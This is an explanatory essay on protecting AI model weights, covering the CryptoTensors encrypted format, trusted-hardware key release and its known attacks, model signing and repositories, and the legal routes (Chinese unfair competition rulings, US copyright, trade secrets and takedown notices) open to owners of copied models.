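Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary model file can use it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that also requires a key. It extends safetensors by encrypting the weights and adding rules about who may receive the key. The researchers, from Huawei and two Chinese universities, designed it for models that an owner wants to distribute without making public, such as one fine-tuned on medical records.

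CryptoTensors controls who can open a model file, but anyone who has opened it can copy the decrypted weights unless the model runs inside special hardware. Researchers with physical access have broken that hardware's protections.

### How the format works

A plain safetensors file has a readable header followed by the raw weights. To make a CryptoTensors file, the owner's program does four things:

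1. It generates a separate random key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor's weights with it.
2. It encrypts all of these tensor keys with one master key and puts the results in the header.
3. It adds a policy to the header, which sets the conditions for receiving the master key, and a note of where to get it.
4. It signs the header, so that nobody can change the policy or the encrypted keys without detection.

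The master key is not in the file. Encrypting the tensor keys with the master key is called key wrapping, and it lets an owner change the master key by re-encrypting only the short tensor keys. The largest model in the paper has 707 tensors and fills about 66 gigabytes, but all the encryption data in its header takes up 178 kilobytes.

The owner can give users the master key directly or leave it with a key broker, a service that releases keys to computers that meet the policy. When a user loads the model, the loading program verifies the signature and checks the part of the policy that applies locally. It then sends the broker the header and details of the user's computer. The broker verifies the signature again, applies its own part of the policy and either returns the master key or refuses.

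The header stays readable, and encryption does not change the length of the weights, so every tensor is still at the position listed in the header. Existing safetensors software can therefore open the file and list its contents, although the weights it reads are meaningless. But competitors can also read the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the architecture.

### An example with two tensors and two users

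Suppose a company's model has only two tensors. Tensor A contains the weights 3 and 7, and tensor B contains the weight 5. In this simplified example, the company encrypts each digit by adding a key and keeping the last digit of the sum. The master key is 6.

| | Tensor A | Tensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3, 7 | 5 |
| Random tensor key | 4 | 9 |
| Encrypted weights (in the file) | 7, 1 | 4 |
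| Wrapped tensor key (in the file) | 0 | 5 |

The company posts the file publicly with a policy that allows only a certain hospital's server to receive the master key. The hospital's server asks the broker for it and gets the 6. It subtracts 6 from each wrapped key, adding 10 if the result is negative, and recovers the tensor keys 4 and 9. It then decrypts the weights in the same way:

tensor A: 7 − 4 = 3 and 1 − 4 + 10 = 7

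tensor B: 4 − 9 + 10 = 5

A rival company downloads the same file, but the broker refuses its request because the rival's server does not meet the policy. The rival can still see that the model has two tensors and how large they are. If it runs the model anyway, it will use the weights 7, 1 and 4 and get nonsense answers.

The rival could break this toy cipher by trying all ten possible master keys. The researchers' tests used AES, a standard cipher, with 256-bit keys. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try.

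### Loading time and memory

Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights. They encrypted every tensor and loaded the models in two popular programs for running language models, Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM. Both worked, but loading took much longer:

| Loading time in seconds | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
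|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 |

The paper reports an average slowdown of about 8 times in vLLM, but its measurements for the six models range from 6 to 20 times and average 13.

Once loaded, the encrypted models ran as fast as the plain ones. In Transformers, Qwen3-32B produced 10.36 tokens a second from the encrypted file and 10.29 from the plain one. A company that loads a model once and runs it for weeks would hardly notice the extra loading time, but it would matter to a service that starts extra copies whenever demand rises.

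These multiples probably exaggerate the delay for a model read from disk. To load Qwen3-32B in 7.6 seconds, the server had to read almost 9 gigabytes a second. A hard disk like the one in the tests reads roughly a quarter of a gigabyte a second, so the server must have kept the file in memory from an earlier run. Reading it from the disk would take more than four minutes, and encryption would lengthen the wait by perhaps 40%.

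Encryption did not affect how much memory the models used on the accelerator, the chip that runs them. But it raised peak use of the server's main memory from 6.4 to 10.2 gigabytes when Transformers loaded Qwen3-32B, and from 65 to 195 gigabytes in a separate test that read every tensor into main memory with PyTorch.

Much of this overhead comes from how the researchers wrote the software. When they timed the loading of one large tensor, decryption took only 13.5% of the total. Copying data within memory took most of the rest, and a better version could reduce that copying.

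Encrypting only some tensors also saves time. With a random tenth of Qwen3-8B's tensors encrypted, saving the model took about 5% longer than without encryption. The researchers suggest encrypting only the parts that the owner has fine-tuned, which makes sense if the rest is already public. Partial encryption would be riskier for a wholly private model, because a thief might be able to retrain the missing tensors. The researchers did not test this attack.

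Anyone can now install the CryptoTensors library. Users can open encrypted models in existing programs by replacing the ordinary safetensors package with a modified one, without changing the programs' code. The format does not cover GGUF files.

### What the owner can control

An owner who encrypts a model can let anyone download it and still control who runs it, because the file is useless without the key. Encryption still protects the model if someone uploads the file elsewhere, whereas a gated repository only controls downloads from that repository.

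The owner has less control over what people use the model for. A policy can check facts about a computer, such as its identity or the software it runs, but it cannot detect whether a customer is breaking a non-commercial licence. Users who already have the master key can also evade the local part of the policy by altering the program that checks it, since that program runs on their own computer. The broker's rules are harder to evade because the broker applies them before releasing the key.

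The owner can withdraw a customer's access by telling the broker to refuse future requests, but the customer may not need to make any. CryptoTensors decrypts each tensor when the program first uses it and keeps the result in ordinary memory to avoid decrypting it again. A customer can save those weights in a plain safetensors file, as the hospital in the example could do with 3, 7 and 5. The hospital could also keep the master key, which opens every copy of the encrypted file.

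Zhu and colleagues do not claim to prevent leaks by authorised recipients. They assume an attacker who has the file but no keys, such as a stranger who finds the file on a torrent or an intruder on Hugging Face's servers. They leave the security of the broker and the delivery of keys outside the paper. Their assumption does not cover the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu, which probably came from authorised recipients, who would also have had the key.

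### Keeping the weights in trusted hardware

An owner who wants customers to run a model without being able to copy it must keep the weights where the customer's system administrators cannot read them. A trusted execution environment can do this. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the hardware stops even the operating system from reading the protected memory and disables debugging tools there. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside.

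The attestation lets the owner release a key to a particular piece of software instead of to a person. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a version of this process:

1. The owner encrypts the model, approves a program for running it, and gives the key and the conditions for its release to a broker.
2. The customer starts the approved program inside the protected area.
3. The broker's checking service sends a new random number.
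4. The hardware signs a report containing that number and a measurement of the program, which is a kind of hash. Because of the random number, the customer cannot reuse an old report.
5. The service checks the report. If everything matches, the broker sends the key to the program over a secure channel.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering queries.

A CryptoTensors policy can require an attestation, but Zhu and colleagues leave building and testing a complete system of this kind to future work.

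Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can encrypt the data that travels to and from the processor. But *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The GPU relies on access rules to keep other programs from reading them.

The loss of speed now seems modest. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In its tests with a 397-billion-weight Qwen model, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length. NVIDIA produced these figures itself, using software it had helped tune for this purpose. Companies that often switch between models may lose more speed, since research reviewed in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference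 on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that moving data between processor and GPU was an important source of delay on older chips.

The customer also needs suitable hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) calls Nvidia's H100 a poor fit outside data centres, where such chips are usually unavailable. A bank could probably rent or buy them, but a dentist who wants to run a speech model on an office computer could not easily.

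### Withdrawing a model after delivery

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in trusted hardware, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for controlling model keys. It goes further than CryptoTensors in letting owners withdraw access. The program running the model must renew its permission at set intervals. If it does not, it must stop answering queries and wipe its key, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique. An owner could thus end a customer's access to a model already on the customer's own servers, which no licence or gated repository can do.

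In Siddique's demonstration, the broker released a key to an approved program and refused it to a modified one. The demonstration used simulated hardware evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested the rules for releasing a key but not the protection itself. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. The standard is still a preview for developers.

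The owner also has to examine the approved program carefully, because an attestation confirms which program is running but not that it is safe. Siddique warns that the customer can still export the weights if the program has a function for doing so.

Even flawless hardware would not prevent someone from stealing a model by querying it. The owner might find this harder to detect than on a hosted service, because in NVIDIA's proposed arrangement the owner sees neither the prompts nor the answers. That privacy is one of the main reasons customers want to run the model themselves.

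### Attacks on trusted hardware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that trusted hardware can fail through flaws in the chips, bugs in the approved program, or tampering by someone in the supply chain. They also mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect traces such as a program's use of the processor's cache.

In a recent attack called TEE.fail, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the data passing through, according to SecurityWeek. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys for signing attestations. With a signing key, an attacker could make an unprotected computer look trustworthy to a broker, which would then send it the model's key. The device used cheap, readily available electronics, and neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, SC Media reports.

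The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server. This limits the risk if the server is in a cloud company's guarded building, but much less if it belongs to the customer, whom the model's owner is trying to stop. An owner with a very valuable model might therefore let customers run it only in the data centre of a cloud company that both sides trust.

The research organisation RAND strongly recommends this kind of hardware for models with dangerous capabilities, but also says the hardware should resist physical attacks. TEE.fail suggests that current server chips do not fully meet that condition.

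Posting an encrypted model publicly also lets a thief download it today and wait for the master key to leak or for someone to break the cipher. This may not matter for a general chatbot that will be out of date in two years, but a model trained on medical records may reveal something about the patients long after it has lost its commercial value.

### Other ways to restrict a model

Several tools already encrypt models. Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can run encrypted models, and Tensorizer, a fast model loader from the cloud company CoreWeave, can encrypt the models it loads. vLLM's documentation includes an example program that imports Tensorizer's encryption options. Zhu and colleagues object that OpenVINO and Windows ML accept only certain formats and tie the model closely to their own software, and that Tensorizer has limited key management. These tools may still suit an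 owner whose customers all use the same software.

Another approach is to alter the network so that it works properly only for someone with a secret key. For example, an owner could shuffle the pixels of every training picture in the same secret order. Authorised users shuffle their own pictures in that order before giving them to the model. Anyone who does not know the order gets poor results. The effect is visible even in a single calculation with the weights 2 and 5 and the inputs 3 and 1:

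correct order: 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11

wrong order: 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17

The model needs no decryption, and a thief who copies its weights from memory does not automatically get the key. But the weights contain most of what the model has learned, so a thief with some labelled pictures may be able to fine-tune it to accept unshuffled ones, probably much more cheaply than training a new model. An authorised user could also share the secret order.

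Hosting the model keeps the weights away from customers. Nvidia, which sells trusted hardware, says that a hosted service protects the owner's model, open weights protect the customer's data, and encrypted delivery to trusted hardware protects both. But hosted services are getting better at protecting data. Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* describes a hosted service that processes prompts inside trusted execution environments, where the company says neither it nor the cloud operator can read them.

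A hosted service can use homomorphic encryption to compute on prompts without decrypting them. Zhu and colleagues dismissed this technique as impractical for large models because a model with about 100 million weights took several minutes per pass through the network. It has since become much faster. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, announced on 30 November that the company Belfort could run an 8-billion-weight Llama model this way at two tokens a second. That is still slow, and it hides the customer's prompts, not the owner's weights. But a fast enough version would give owners less reason to hand over the weights to customers who want to run a model themselves only to keep their data private.

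### Model signing

Owners can also sign a model so that people can check where the files came from, though signing does not restrict access. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a specification for this in 2025. The publisher hashes every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The publisher stores the signature separately from these files, so the method works with any file format.

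A user who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If someone has changed even one weight, the hashes will not match. The user still has to decide whether to trust the signer (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026).

Signing does not hide the weights, so anyone can still read and run them. A thief can also replace the owner's signature with their own. The new signature would be valid, because a signature proves who signed the files, not who trained the model. If the owner's signature has a reliable date, however, it could help show who had the weights first, which a similarity score cannot do.

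CryptoTensors' own signature covers only the header. For each encrypted tensor, the header contains a tag that exposes any change to the data. The paper describes no such tag for unencrypted tensors, so an owner who encrypts only part of a model would be wise to sign the complete files as well.

### Encrypted models on public repositories

No major repository seems to have built-in support for encrypted models, such as a key broker for owners. In *When Secure Isn't*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared the documented security measures of five platforms in September 2025. Hugging Face documented its upload scans, but Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub documented no explicit measures. The researchers studied dangers to people who download models, so they may have paid less attention to features that protect owners.

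Repositories can store an encrypted file like any other, and at least one company, KoalaVault, has built a service on this. Its tool *Koava*, released in February 2026, converts safetensors files to CryptoTensors and can upload them to Hugging Face. Customers can then open the model in vLLM with software that gets the keys through KoalaVault. The owner doesn't have to run a broker but has to trust KoalaVault with the keys.

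Encrypted models arguably defeat the purpose of a public repository. Nobody can inspect or adapt an encrypted model without the owner's permission, and new users cannot open it if the broker shuts down. Encryption can also hide copying. A company could fine-tune someone else's open-weight model, encrypt the result and sell it, and the original owner could not compare the two sets of weights.

The counterargument is that owners would mainly encrypt models they would otherwise keep private. The public would then lose nothing, and a hospital would gain a model it could run without sending patients' data elsewhere. This is convincing as long as owners who would have published their weights openly do not start encrypting them. Repositories could help by labelling encrypted models clearly and excluding them from searches for open ones.

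Whether encryption suits a model depends on what its users need to do with it. The researchers who received LLaMA needed to study and modify it, and hardware that stopped them from copying the weights would also have prevented any experiment Meta had not approved in advance. Mistral's early customers presumably needed only Miqu's answers, so encrypted delivery to trusted hardware would have suited that model much better.

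## Legal protection for model weights

When technical controls fail, an owner can sue the person who took the weights or ask a platform to remove them. Both usually require a legal right in the weights. In 2025 a Chinese appeal court relied on unfair competition law to rule for an owner whose model a competitor had copied. In the United States, an owner probably has to rely on trade secret law, which no longer protects the weights once they are widely known, or on a contract, which binds only the people who accepted it.

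### The copied comic effect

On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turns a user's face into a comic character in real time. On 4 August Yiruike added a very similar effect to its camera app, B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, alleging that Yiruike had copied the structure and weights of Douyin's model.

Zhong Lun's *人工智能3.0* (2025), a Chinese law firm's collection of essays on AI, describes how Douyin made the model. The company chose a Japanese comic style and hired artists to redraw more than 50,000 photographs of faces in it. Its engineers then adapted CycleGAN, a public model for converting pictures from one style to another, and trained it on the paired photographs and drawings. The engineers repeatedly adjusted the structure and weights, and the artists corrected flaws that the model could not fix.

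Nobody proved how Yiruike obtained the model, so the courts inferred the copying. Douyin's effect had been public for seven weeks, which gave Yiruike an opportunity to copy it. The two apps produced similar faces from the same photograph, with the same flaws, while another company's converter gave clearly different results. The models were also very similar internally, including in the data of the layers that scan the picture. Experts thought it unlikely that two teams had independently arrived at such similar designs.

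Yiruike replied that an outside firm had developed its model independently, but Yiruike could not produce adequate records of the training and tuning, and the courts held this against it. This helps model owners, because normally only the accused company has records of how it trained its model. If Alibaba sued Huawei over Pangu and showed a close enough match, Huawei might have to produce such records too.

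The trial court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, about $220,000 in all. Douyin had also asked for an order to stop the copying, but the court dismissed its other claims, according to 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, an official Beijing casebook on technology law. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025, as Schwegman's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* reports.

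The award may not deter other copiers, because it is less than a third of what Sun and colleagues estimated it costs to develop a model for a phone app ($772,040).

### Why Douyin won under unfair competition law

Both courts relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause covering dishonest business conduct that no more specific rule addresses. The appeal court found that the two companies competed for the same users, that Douyin had invested heavily in the model, and that Yiruike's effect could replace Douyin's. It also recognised, as a standard of business ethics for the industry, that a company may not directly use a structure and weights that another company has improved through training without that company's permission.

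Yiruike objected that Douyin had built on an open model. The trial court rejected the objection because Yiruike had not shown that the open model had a strict "copyleft" licence, which would oblige people to share what they build on it. A developer who builds on a public model can therefore have a protected interest in the improvements, though a stricter licence might change the result. Yiruike also alleged that Douyin had obtained its training photographs illegally. The appeal court found no evidence that the photographs were directly connected to the choice of the model's structure and weights.

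In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court named the dispute a "typical case". According to Schwegman's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, such cases encourage Chinese courts to rule consistently, although China has no common-law system of precedent. But the Beijing casebook warns judges not to apply the general clause too broadly. Two models may resemble each other because both companies used public research or made lawful improvements, and the law should allow for that.

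The ruling leaves open whether copyright can protect a model in China. Douyin claimed copyright in the comic pictures, not in the weights. The trial court rejected this claim because it did not regard collecting training data or building a tool as creative work in the legal sense, and because the user's face largely determines the picture. Neither side appealed on this point, so the appeal court did not consider it.

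### Whether copyright covers weights

US copyright requires a human author. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office reaffirmed that nobody can own copyright in a work made entirely by AI, according to Neal and Leroy's *Taking a Closer Look*. In March 2025 a federal appeals court refused to let the inventor Stephen Thaler register a picture with an AI system as its author. It ruled that a human being must create a work "in the first instance", as quoted in The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) explains.

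These decisions concern what models produce, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) applies similar reasoning to the models themselves. A training program sets the weights automatically, so no human writes them. Even if a court found a human author, it might refuse protection because weights are functional, and copyright protects the expression of an idea, not a procedure for getting a result.

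Zhong Lun illustrates the authorship problem with the formula y = ax + b. A programmer could write a = 2 and b = 1 into a program. In training, the programmer would instead give the computer examples, such as:

x = 1, y = 3

x = 2, y = 5

The computer would then work out that a = 2 and b = 1. Both programs give the same answers, but a human chose the numbers only in the first.

The argument for copyright is that people choose the data, algorithm and settings before and during training, though *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether these choices give them authorship of the weights. Douyin would have had a stronger case than most because its staff chose a style, commissioned the drawings and kept correcting the results. Zhong Lun also compares a model to compiled software, which the law protects even though people can't easily read it. The comparison fits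 the model's structure, which engineers describe in code, better than its weights.

Another argument is that the weights are a compressed copy of the training data, or a work derived from it. But the copyright would then come from the data, which mostly belongs to other people if the company trained its model on the web. Such companies also have good reason to avoid this argument because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, they tend to respond to lawsuits from writers and artists by saying that models rarely or never store copies of training material.

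I find the case against copyright protection for model weights stronger in the United States, because the people who train a model don't choose the individual weights. But Chae and colleagues say there is no settled precedent. They also found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face have permissive licences. The owners of those models ask for little more than credit, so they have less to lose if copyright does not apply.

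### Trade secrets, leaks and publication

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not need a human author, so private weights fit the definition well.

Trade secret awards can be large. In one of the Supreme People's Court's typical cases for 2025, former employees had used their old employer's design data and software for industrial compressors at a rival company. The award was 166 million yuan, about 100 times what Douyin received. In another of these cases, the court protected a process for purifying a protein because the process as a whole was not public, even though some of its steps were. By the same reasoning, a model fine-tuned from a public one could still be a trade secret.

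Reasonable protection doesn't have to be perfect. An owner would normally limit access to people who need the weights, have them sign confidentiality agreements, and keep the files encrypted or in a private repository. The owner should also record who had access. A gated repository that approves everyone automatically would look much weaker in court, especially if users don't promise to keep the files confidential.

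A company that deliberately publishes its material loses trade secret protection for it. The Beijing casebook describes a company that recorded 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin and published 200 of them under an open licence. A rival offered those 200 hours on its own website. The court rejected the trade secret claim because the company had made the recordings public. The company still won 102,300 yuan for unfair competition, partly because the rival had not followed the licence. The award is encouraging for Chinese owners of open-weight models, although the case concerned data rather than model weights.

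After a leak, the owner can sue the leaker and, in the United States, anyone who uses the information when they know or should know that it was leaked. But if enough people obtain the files, the information may stop being secret, so an owner who acts within hours has a better chance than one who waits for weeks. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court overturned an order against posting a program that revealed how to unlock DVDs, because copies had already spread widely online. Meta would have faced the same difficulty with LLaMA once the torrent was circulating.

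Trade secret law also generally lets people take apart a product they obtained lawfully. Experts in the Douyin case said a technician could extract the model from the app and decrypt it. Zhong Lun therefore thinks Douyin was sensible not to bring a trade secret claim. Other developers who put models in phone apps have the same problem.

### Whether a licence reaches later downloaders

A licence can work as a contract, but only between the owner and the people who accept it. A user who republishes a gated model against its terms breaks that contract, but a company that finds the copy under a false MIT licence has made no agreement with the owner.

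If copyright covers the weights, the company still needs the owner's permission to copy them. If copyright does not cover them, the company may not need permission at all. The owner's likely claims in the United States are as follows:

| Person with the weights | Copyright claim, if copyright covers weights | Trade secret claim, if the weights were secret | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved user who republishes them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
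| Stranger who knows that they leaked | Yes | Yes, until the leak makes them generally known | No |
| Stranger misled by a false licence | Yes | Probably not before learning of the leak | No |

Even the contract claim is uncertain. Henderson and Lemley explain that some US courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, and that the outcome depends partly on which regional court hears the case. As of December 2024, they knew of no model owner that had sued to enforce its limits on use, even where misuse was obvious.

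They only partly regret this and would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, because companies can use broad terms to discourage research and competition. This is a good argument against letting each company write its own rules for a model it has published. It is less convincing when a thief has taken weights that the owner never released, because the owner is trying to keep them private.

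### Takedown notices

An owner who wants a copy removed quickly will usually send a notice before suing. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a platform can avoid paying damages for its users' copyright infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a valid notice. The copyright owner or an authorised representative can send one. It must:

- identify the copyrighted work and the files that allegedly infringe it
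- give the sender's contact details and signature
- state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and that the notice is accurate
- declare, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner

The sender of a takedown notice does not have to prove that copyright covers the weights, but may have to pay damages for a knowingly false claim. If the uploader objects, the platform can restore the files unless the owner sues promptly. For a model made in the United States, the owner must normally apply to register the copyright before suing, and the Copyright Office might refuse because the weights have no human author. The owner could still sue after a refusal, but from a weak position.

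A platform that ignores a valid notice loses its protection from damages but is not automatically liable. The owner still has to prove infringement, which is impossible if the weights have no copyright. But most platforms would rather remove one model than test the question in court. Notices may therefore work even when the claim behind them is doubtful, which helps owners but could hurt wrongly accused developers. The method has limits, however. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up on its notices over LLaMA as the model spread and people began to contest them.

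The DMCA procedure does not cover trade secrets or broken contracts. An owner can still tell a platform that a model is stolen, but US law shields websites from many claims over what their users post. European Union law is broader. It lets anyone notify a platform of content they believe is illegal, and a platform that knowingly leaves illegal content up can lose its protection from liability.

The EU's strictest platform rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, note that even GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023. They conclude that model repositories are largely outside both the rules for social media and the rules for AI developers.

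### How platforms decide what to remove

A platform can also remove a model under its own rules, without a legal claim. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from 4chan, used it to post more than 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered this case. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the features that made it easy to try, but staff later blocked access completely.

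Gorwa and Veale explain that models are hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. A model can contain text that it memorised in training. Researchers found that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt retrieves copyrighted text, a platform that ignores a notice about the model might be liable for hosting that text.

When moderators assess a model as a tool, they can consider what the uploader intended, what people have done with it, or what they might do with it. The uploader's intention is the easiest to judge, because it is often clear from the model's title and description. The other two require monitoring or expert predictions, which few platforms have the staff for. Stolen weights are a different problem, because the model may be harmless and its description accurate except for the owner's name.

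A Chinese court has held a platform liable over a model that users shared. The model generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, as Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China* reports. The court found that the platform had not done enough to prevent its users' infringement, and ordered it to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan. It also accepted that the platform's training service had many legitimate uses, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. Because the claimant owned the rights to the character, not to a model, it remains unclear whether a company like Douyin could win a similar claim against a platform that hosted its stolen weights.

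### Training on a service's answers

Companies whose terms forbid customers to train competing models on their services' output are unlikely to win a copyright claim against customers who do so. The output may have no human author, and many providers give customers whatever rights exist in it. Under OpenAI's terms, for instance, the customer owns the output. Anthropic transfers its rights on condition that the customer follows its terms, but that condition gives Anthropic little protection if it had no rights to transfer.

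That leaves a contract claim against the account holder. Someone who opens fake accounts has still accepted the terms, but the provider must identify them. A developer who collects answers that other people have posted online may never have accepted the terms. Henderson and Lemley add that courts might refuse to enforce a ban on building competing models because it restricts competition, and that US hacking law offers limited help. In practice, providers close accounts. OpenAI has threatened to ban users who try to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning.

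Chinese unfair competition law might give a provider more protection against distillation. The standard in the Douyin case covers direct use of another company's model structure and weights, but a distilled model has its own weights. In another dispute in the Beijing casebook, however, a company had copied more than 50,000 short videos and users' comments from a competitor's app and shown them in its own. The court awarded the competitor 5 million yuan because the company had exploited the competitor's investment without bearing similar costs. An AI provider could argue that collecting millions of its model's answers to build a rival model exploits its investment in the same way. The distiller would reply that it paid for the answers and did not republish them.
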